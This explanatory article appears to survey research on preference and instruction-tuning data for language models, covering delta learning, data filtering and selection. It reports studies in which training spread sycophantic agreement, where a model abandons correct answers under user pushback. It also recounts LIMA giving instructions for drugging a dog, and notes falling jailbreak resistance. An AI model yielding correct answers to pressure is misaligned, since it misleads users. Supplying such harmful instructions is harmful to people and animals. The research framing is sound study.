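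In practice, judges' mistakes are related because close pairs are hard for everyone, and in some pairs neither answer is better. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels can also repeat GPT-4's mistakes. Agreement or disagreement between judges therefore doesn't prove whether a label is right, but disagreement can help identify pairs worth checking again.

Djuhera and colleagues' own experiments support this. They used FsfairX's verdicts, along with labels for each prompt's quality, difficulty and subject from Llama 3.3 70B, to build a new mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets:

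1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is rated good or excellent and isn't very easy, and FsfairX agrees with the label.
2. Drop the quarter of each dataset whose chosen answers have the lowest reward scores. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 maths and code pairs that the earlier steps had removed, then 3,000 pairs about information and reasoning, with average prompts but high reward scores.

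The result has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than Tülu 3's data. The team also tested some of the filters separately:

| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Filtered by FsfairX's agreement only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Filtered by prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Filtered by prompt quality and balanced by task | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

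Keeping only the pairs whose labels matched FsfairX's ranking gave the worst result for both models. The Llama model did especially badly on MATH, a test of competition problems, scoring 13.8 compared with 22.7 for the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. FsfairX may score maths answers inaccurately, or the filter may have left too few maths pairs. Either way, the filter removed a lot of useful data. On a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, the same filter helped by only 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with a large gap between the two rewards made both models worse.

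UltraMix beat Tülu 3's data on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Leaving out TruthfulQA still gives a lead of 1.7 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen, so contamination from that test doesn't fully explain the result. But UltraMix is mostly a filtered version of Tülu 3's data, with 81% of its examples coming from there and only 4% from UltraFeedback.

The published pair counts don't quite fit the recipe. UltraFeedback supplied 15% of the 170,000-pair version, or about 25,500 pairs, but only about 8,400 pairs in the final mixture. The last step is supposed to add pairs, and while duplicate removal could explain some swaps, it could not explain a drop that large while the total grows. The gain over Tülu 3's data is consistent enough to take seriously, but it's less clear which pairs produced it.

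### Several values, one verdict

A label can also be debatable because people want different things from an answer. Binarising by the mean gives each of the four ratings equal weight, but other weights are possible. If $s_k$ is an answer's rating for quality $k$ and $w_k$ is that quality's weight, answer A beats answer B when

$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big) > 0$$

In the bread example, A leads by one point on instruction-following and one on honesty, ties on truthfulness, and trails by one on helpfulness. With equal weights, the differences sum to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and A wins. If helpfulness counts three times as much, the weighted sum is $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$ and B wins. Changing the weights reverses the preference pair even though GPT-4's ratings stay the same.

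People also count some errors more heavily than others when they give an overall score, and the score doesn't show how much each one counted. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had annotators mark ten kinds of error and give each answer an overall score, then estimated how much each error lowered that score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A dataset with only one human score per answer can therefore favour a fluent mistake over a cautious refusal.

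UltraFeedback's raw file at least lets people reweight the four ratings, but none of them measures safety. If a user asked how to secretly drug a neighbour's dog, a polite refusal might score 2 for instruction-following, 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness, a mean of 3.5. Accurate instructions could average close to 5 and would then become the chosen answer.

*Helpful or Safe?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, looked for signs of this conflict. It had three scorers compare the answers in 500 random UltraFeedback pairs:

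| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety score | 45.2% |

Skywork wasn't trained on UltraFeedback, so its 73.0% is better evidence than FsfairX's results that general reward models agree with about three quarters of the labels. The safety score comes from a part of ArmoRM trained on BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset. It agreed with the labels slightly less than half the time, and the paper gives a 3.3% probability of a result at least that far from 50% by chance. The paper concludes that the labels reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

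That is plausible, given what GPT-4 rated, but 45.2% agreement is weak evidence that the labels favour unsafe answers. Most of UltraFeedback's prompts are harmless, like the one about bread. Djuhera and colleagues' classifier marked 95% to 98% of the examples in the datasets they studied as safe, which suggests that only 10 to 25 of the 500 pairs raised any safety issue. Even if the safety scorer contradicted the label on all 25 and matched it half the time on the rest, agreement would be 47.5%. The remaining difference could be chance, or the scorer may have given some harmless answers higher scores for reasons largely unrelated to safety, such as being shorter.

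A different safety scorer could also give different results. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that safety labels have no clear ground truth, because they depend partly on the background of the people who give them. A scorer trained on one safety dataset learns to judge answers by that dataset's standards. Using several safety scorers, only on pairs where one answer could do harm, would give a much better estimate of how often UltraFeedback rewards the wrong one.

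## Can the strength of the answering models replace a judge?

Delta learning avoids a judge's mistakes by labelling answers only according to which model wrote them. A stronger model writes every chosen answer and a weaker model writes every rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a student model learns from the difference (the "delta") between the two answers in a preference pair. If they are right, training on two answers that are both worse than the student's own could still improve the student.

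Of the invented answers about bread, C gives no cause and D confidently gives a false one. A student model that can already explain starch would get worse by copying C. But DPO only trains it to prefer C to D. If it learns from this to avoid confident falsehoods, it could improve on questions where it already does better than C.

### Experiments with weak answers

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and removed every answer written by a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama chat models on the weak answers that remained. The scores are averages over eight tests.

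| Student | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the larger model to copy the weak answers lowered its score by almost eight points, while training it to prefer them to even weaker ones raised it by 0.6. Zephyr had reported a similar contrast between SFT and DPO on UltraFeedback's chosen answers, but without deliberately removing the good ones.

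The next experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

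SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses in each pair, far past anything in the data, until it turned almost every word into a heading. This is strong evidence that the model learns from the difference. It also shows a risk, since the pairs contained no information about where to stop.

In a more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with DPO on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so no chosen answer could be better than what it already wrote. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 would be weak evidence alone, but all three changes went in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

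### Matching Tülu 3 without a judge

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 chat model. For the original data, GPT-4o had judged answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, at a cost of roughly $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts and the SFT model but had one small model write all the chosen answers and a smaller one from the same family write the rejected ones. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computing power.

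The table gives averages over 11 tests, for the model that wrote the chosen answers and for the 8-billion-parameter student after DPO.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | many models | 63.0 |

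The best dataset built without a judge and the judged one differed by only 0.4 points, which is best treated as a tie. But Qwen 2.5 3B is a weak teacher only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 on that test doesn't show that it learned anything beyond its teacher's level. The Llama pair is better evidence that a student can do so. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the student's 76.0, yet the student rose to 81.5.

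Model size was a decent substitute for a judge's label. When GPT-4o relabelled the best small-model dataset, it agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from size-based labels.

The researchers made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to find out how large the difference in quality between answers should be. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the average gap grew, but the gains levelled off at about 0.55 points. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, making them better helped little.

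Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over the 32B's, or over the 14B's, made it worse than it had been before DPO. In each pairing, the preferred and rejected answers were both much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely, so a builder can't just pick the two strongest models available.

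### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives yes-or-no answers. Each model is a direction $\theta$ in $d$-dimensional space, and $\theta^*$ is the direction that always gives the right answer. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

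Two teachers label each example. The better teacher, $\theta_c$, supplies the chosen label, and the worse one, $\theta_r$, supplies the rejected label. On average, training moves the student along the difference between their directions:

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from their errors. Training helps a student with cosine $\alpha_0$ if

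$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the errors in $v$ line up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so $e$ is usually close to zero.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309, so the left side is $0.279 \times 0.345 = 0.096$. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

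The improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular and the student's direction has length 1, adding $0.08v$ raises its accuracy from 80% to 80.2%, which is about the highest it can reach. Adding $0.2v$ lowers it to 79.8%. So the proof explains why a weak pair can move the student in the right direction and why too much training does harm, but it doesn't explain a six-point gain in a language model. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, and language models trained on similar web text probably share many mistakes.

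### How Olmo 3 combined the two methods

The Allen Institute used delta learning in Olmo 3 after its attempt to modernise the UltraFeedback recipe produced data that did no better than the old. The attempt, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), used GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the answers. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left too little contrast between the chosen and rejected ones.

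They fixed this by lowering the quality of the rejected answers. For every prompt, they included some answers from weak models and rejected the worst answer, rather than a random one as in Zephyr's data. The average in the table covers nine tests, including the three shown.

| Preference data | Average | MATH | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| The previous Olmo's data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
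| New judge and models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| The same, with weak models and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Delta and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

Delta pairs were better for maths, judged pairs were better for obeying explicit constraints, and the mixture kept both strengths. This supports the team's view that the two kinds complement each other. However, most of the mixture's lead in average score comes from BIG-Bench Hard. Without that test, the mixture leads delta pairs by about one point and judged pairs by about 1.6.

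The final preference set for the 7-billion-parameter chat model has about 260,000 pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break it down as follows:

| Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 delta pairs | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B |
| 125,000 judged pairs | GPT-4.1's pick from a pool of 23 open models | A worse answer from the same pool |
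| 10,000 multi-turn pairs | A stronger model's final reply | A weaker model's final reply |

The two conversations in each multi-turn pair differ only in the last reply. For half of the pairs, a model extended a prompt with follow-up requests. For the other half, it added earlier turns containing related questions or paraphrases of the prompt.

Both main methods favoured long answers. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the delta pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. The team therefore kept a chat or multi-turn pair only if the lengths of its two answers were within 100 tokens of each other.

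Olmo 3 shows that contrast can help where copying a strong model fails. During development of the reasoning version, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 70.3 on ten tests, and Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the student's score to 64.5, but DPO that preferred those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's raised it to 72.9. The team guesses that the student had already seen better examples during SFT. These results don't test the claim about weak data, because Qwen3 32B is much stronger than the student.

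### A single pair of models makes style a shortcut

Two fixed models differ in their habits as well as in the quality of their answers. In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argued that a student can learn those habits instead of quality. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the rejected model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer was chosen with accuracy

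$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Take $p_c = 0.8$ and $p_r = 0.3$, and guess that the answer with bullets is the chosen one:

| Which answers have bullets? | Share of pairs | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 | 0.19, by tossing a coin |
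| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Bullets alone predict 75% of the labels, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullets in maths answers and fewer in recipes, the two differences can cancel out in the average, but a student model can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

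When many models write the answers, one that often uses bullet points will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points become a less reliable shortcut for predicting which answer was chosen. The shortcut still works to some extent if better answers are more likely to have bullet points.

Curci and colleagues found large differences of this kind in real data. Qwen3 4B's chosen answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a judged dataset that used many models. OLMo 2 pairs showed almost no length difference, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on the formatting of one such pair's maths answers. It could tell a random chosen answer from a random rejected one 83% of the time, and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

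They then kept the prompts of the judged dataset and replaced its answers with answers from a single pair of models, repeating this for five different pairs. The table shows the change in average score after DPO, in percentage points. The first row covers four tests, and the other rows cover seven.

| Student | Many models and a judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
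| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

During training, the students learned to rank single-pair answers correctly much more often than judged ones, yet their test scores barely changed. This is consistent with learning a shortcut, but nobody removed the style differences and repeated the training to check. The judged dataset also has both more models and a judge, so comparing it with single pairs doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

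The last column separates the two. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by test scores. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and chose the answer from the higher one. More variety helped three of the four students, but it recovered less than half of the judged data's advantage. Much of the gain came from IFEval, one of the three tests used to sort the models. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

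These results seem to contradict Geng and colleagues, who also trained OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter SFT model on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The model averaged 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on the judged OLMo 2 data. But Curci and colleagues didn't test that pair of models, and most of their students were much smaller. The length shortcut may also have been weaker in the earlier data, where the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. Length can't explain everything, because the OLMo 2 pairs had no such shortcut and still lowered the 1B student's score. For now, the strength of the answering models can replace a judge in some setups, but a builder can't tell in advance which ones.

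### A trait that no example shows

Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's preference data also carried a trait that, unlike style, readers couldn't see in the answers. The trait was sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects.

The tests used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first. After each correct answer, the user pushed back with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", without suggesting another answer. During the DPO stage, the rate at which Olmo 3 7B dropped its correct answer rose from about 12% to 32%.

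| Training after SFT | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on Olmo 3's full preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

SFT on the chosen answers had less than half the effect of DPO, so copying Qwen3 32B can't explain most of the rise. Qwen3 32B, which wrote those answers, dropped only 13.6% of its own correct answers. The student trained on delta pairs far exceeded it on this measure, as it did on bold headings. Six other methods that train on good and bad answers had at least as strong an effect as DPO.

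The mathematics of DPO suggests a reason. If model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x, y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This reward is high for anything that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, including replies to situations absent from the training data. Qwen3 32B gave in about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, a natural log-ratio of 3.1. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers and found that the teachers' log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$).

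Results with OLMo 2 teachers fit the explanation well. The 32-billion-parameter model gave in 27% of the time, twice as often as Qwen3 32B, but the 7-billion-parameter model gave in 46% of the time. Choosing the larger model's answers over the smaller one's left the student at 11.9%, slightly below where it started. The student's result depended on the difference between the teachers, not on how sycophantic the chosen one was.

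But Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B (5.3% versus 6.7%), and preferring its answers to the 4B model's still doubled the student's rate to 24.5%. Reversing that pair cut the rate to 6.6%. In both cases, the log-ratio predicts a small change in the opposite direction. In every Llama pair and every other Qwen pair, the larger teacher was also the more sycophantic one, so something else that comes with size may explain part of the correlation.

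The rise also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO hardly changed that. Preference training extended an existing weakness to milder objections. Reversing the labels isn't a practical fix either, since it trains the student to prefer a very weak model's answers. The student trained on reversed labels scored 39% on the full MMLU test, partly because many of its replies contained no clear choice, while the student trained on the original labels scored 58%.

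The result held for a second student, Tülu 3 8B. Its original judged data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but new answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. Both students are small, and models can also be sycophantic outside multiple-choice questions.

### Why reading the dataset isn't enough

Someone checking Olmo 3's preference data for sycophancy would probably have approved it. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the chosen and rejected replies both do what the user asks, but the chosen one does it better.

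Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer agreed with the user's opinions. About 6% of both chosen and rejected answers showed agreement. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Comparisons within pairs therefore suggest that the dataset discourages sycophancy.

Automatic filtering barely helped. One method selects pairs where the difference in the model's internal activity between the chosen and rejected answers resembles the change DPO made to that activity. Deleting 30,000 pairs this way had previously reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here deleting as many as 60,000 had little effect. Another method ranks pairs by how likely they are to make a student yield to pressure, but training on the top 25,000 made a student less than three percentage points more sycophantic than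 training on a random 25,000.

Random samples of the delta pairs show why:

| Delta pairs used | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Training on any 75,000 pairs produces about as much sycophancy as training on the full preference set. If almost every pair reflects a little of the difference between the two teachers, the sycophancy doesn't come from a small group of bad examples that could be deleted.

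Researchers have found other cases of models picking up traits from harmless-looking data, and call one form of this subliminal learning. In those experiments, they carefully removed any reference to the trait from the data. Olmo 3 is more worrying in one respect, because its developers were following a normal recipe and weren't trying to pass on a trait.

Geng and colleagues had seen a possible early sign of this in 2025, when their best student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest that the student learned this from its teachers, since Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. But the score also fell, to 82.0, for the student trained on the Llama pair, even though the larger Llama was harder to jailbreak than the smaller one. Training on Tülu 3's judged data lowered the score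 to 79.1, so the prompts that these datasets share probably caused some of the drop.

Reading a dataset is still a good way to find wrong labels, leaked test questions and harmful text. To catch a trait that is spread this thinly, a builder has to test the models that wrote the answers, ideally before generating the data, and then test a student model trained on it. Other people can test the answering models only if the dataset records which model wrote each answer. Blank and colleagues couldn't do this for Tülu 3's original pairs because they lack that record.

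## How do quality, quantity and diversity trade off?

A team building an open dataset can usually get far more examples than it needs. It can keep them all, keep only those that score well, or keep a varied sample. Strict filtering leaves fewer examples and often fewer kinds of task, while adding more examples usually means accepting worse ones.

### How researchers measure the three

Quantity is normally the number of examples, although that hides big differences in length. Quality is usually a score from an LLM judge or a reward model, so any bias in the scorer, such as a bias toward long answers, affects which examples survive. Diversity has no agreed measure. Researchers use at least four:

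| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels | A model sorts examples into categories such as maths or advice | Broad categories hide repetition |
| Verb–noun counts | A program finds each instruction's main verb and object, such as "write" and "poem", and counts the different pairs | Many questions have no such pair |
| Embedding distance | A program measures how far each instruction's embedding is from that of its nearest neighbour | The distances shrink as a dataset grows |
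| Variety of output | The trained model answers one prompt several times, and a program compares the answers | It describes the model, not the dataset |

Embedding distance gives instruction $i$, with embedding $e_i$, the score $\min_{j \neq i} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$, so an instruction with an exact copy in the dataset scores zero. The measures can give different results. For example, articles on the advice site wikiHow cover very different subjects, so their embeddings would be far apart, but nearly all of them answer a "how to" question.

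### The case for a thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) makes the best-known argument for small datasets. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

LIMA used 1,000 training examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an academic collection. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a consistent style of answer, and they trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the examples using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

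Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude and 58% against Google's Bard. Those figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's data, which has 52 times as many examples as LIMA's.

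To separate the effects of quality, quantity and diversity, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the models' answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Models trained on the filtered examples also scored higher than models trained on wikiHow articles, which have good answers but less varied questions. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades. The extra examples came from the same site and passed the same filter, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of adding new kinds of task.

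A different experiment gives the hypothesis stronger support. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. Adding 30 conversations to the training data reduced this to one of 46 turns. Thirty examples are unlikely to have taught the model how to hold a conversation, so it probably had most of that ability already.

LIMA's test was fairly easy for it, though, since 43 of the 50 test prompts that the team checked by hand resembled some training example in format. Its 13 training examples of refusing harmful requests also weren't enough to make it refuse reliably. When a user asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it, whereas Humpback declined the same request.

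### Filtering and selecting automatically

Choosing examples by hand is slow, so *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each Alpaca answer from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these took 14 minutes, compared with 80 for the full dataset. In a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, human raters preferred the model trained on the filtered data 63 times and the one trained on the full dataset 33 times, with 64 ties.

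ChatGPT was not told to preserve the mix of tasks when filtering, and it removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage on coding questions. It scored 38.8% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, against 40.9% for the model trained on the full dataset.

Chen and colleagues also found that more data helped when its quality stayed the same. Models trained on random subsets of 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229. Humpback likewise improved steeply with more web pairs that had passed its filter.

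DEITA, a method from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, selects for complexity, quality and variety together:

1. Take 2,000 Alpaca examples and have ChatGPT make each instruction harder, five times in a row.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions at once and have it score their complexity. Scored one at a time, most examples get similar marks.
3. Train a small model to predict these scores, so that ChatGPT doesn't have to read the whole dataset.
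4. Do the same for quality, with five successive improvements to each answer.
5. Multiply the two scores and sort the dataset by the result.
6. Go down the list and skip any example too similar to one already selected.

With invented scores, the last two steps might look like this:

| Request | Complexity × quality | Highest similarity to a selected example | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does bread go stale in the fridge but not in the freezer? | 4 × 5 = 20 | – | Yes |
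| Explain why fridges make bread stale and freezers don't | 4 × 4.5 = 18 | 0.96 | No |
| Plan a week of meals that uses up two loaves | 5 × 3 = 15 | 0.55 | Yes |
| How cold should a freezer be? | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.60 | Only if there is room |

The similarity cut-off is 0.9. (The paper calls this number a distance, but the rule makes sense only if it is a similarity.) Multiplying the scores can rank a hard question with a mediocre answer above an easy one with a perfect answer.

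Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from each of two collections and trained LLaMA 13B on them. The strong collection contained ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM data, and the weak one contained Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN data. The table shows MT-Bench scores when they selected by one criterion at a time.

| Selected by | Strong collection | Weak collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.84 | 4.93 |
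| Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Quality of the answer | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Length of the answer | 5.94 | 5.65 |

In the weak collection, selecting the longest answers worked almost as well as using the trained quality scorer. Because GPT-4 judged the test, part of the gain attributed to quality may have come from longer answers.

Selecting examples from the strong collection by all three criteria gave a score of 6.46. LIMA's 1,000 examples gave the same base model 4.29, far below the score from 6,000 random examples. ChatGPT wrote most of the answers in the strong collection, which may have raised the scores from a GPT-4 judge, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on LIMA's recipe for smaller models.

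DEITA also worked with a better base model. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 6,000 selected examples and then, with DPO, on 10,000 random UltraFeedback pairs. The resulting model scored 7.55 on MT-Bench, while Zephyr had scored 7.34 with about 16 times as much data. The two models were level on AlpacaEval. As Liu and colleagues selected more examples from the strong collection of 300,000, scores rose and then fell. Training on 3,000 selected examples worked about as well as training on the whole collection.

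### Where more data keeps helping

All these tests mainly reward good chat. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, then gave both the GSM8K test:

| Training data | Correct answers | Share of comparisons won, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
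| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| GSM8K problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. It used LIMA's judging prompt, which suits conversation better than arithmetic, but the result still shows that win rates can be very misleading. Both models were trained on the same number of examples, so the difference in accuracy came from the kind of data.

For quantity, Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

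$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, a model with 40% accuracy would reach 46% after one doubling and 61% after three. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten eventually.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. The superficial alignment hypothesis seems about right for format but wrong for reasoning.

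*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had found the same split in LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. General chat ability appeared with about 1,000 ShareGPT examples and improved only slowly afterwards. Maths kept improving with more data at every model size. Coding improved steadily only in the largest model, perhaps because the training examples differed from the test.

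They also trained on a mixture of the three kinds of data. This usually beat training on one kind alone when examples were scarce, but did worse with the full datasets. The balance between chat data and specialised data mattered less than the amount of each. A builder can therefore keep the chat portion small and devote most of the budget to maths and code.

### Choosing from millions of examples

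Most selection methods have been shown to work on collections of 100,000 to 300,000 examples, but many fail on larger ones. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods in which a model scores data without outside help, using two collections of around a million examples or more. It reports that almost none clearly beat random selection, and that variety mattered more than high quality scores. Random selection is hard to beat because it keeps roughly the variety of the original collection.

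In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected training data from up to 5.8 million examples, which was all the data the Tülu 2 team had considered. For each of seven tests, they selected 10,000 examples, trained Llama 2 7B on them and measured its score. The table gives the average.

| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
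|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Text the base model finds hardest to predict | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Answers that the instruction does little to make predictable (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to sample questions (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Only RDS+ improved with a larger collection, and the other three methods got worse, even though a good method should benefit from having more to choose from. Text that is hard to predict is often low in quality, and a larger collection contains more of it.

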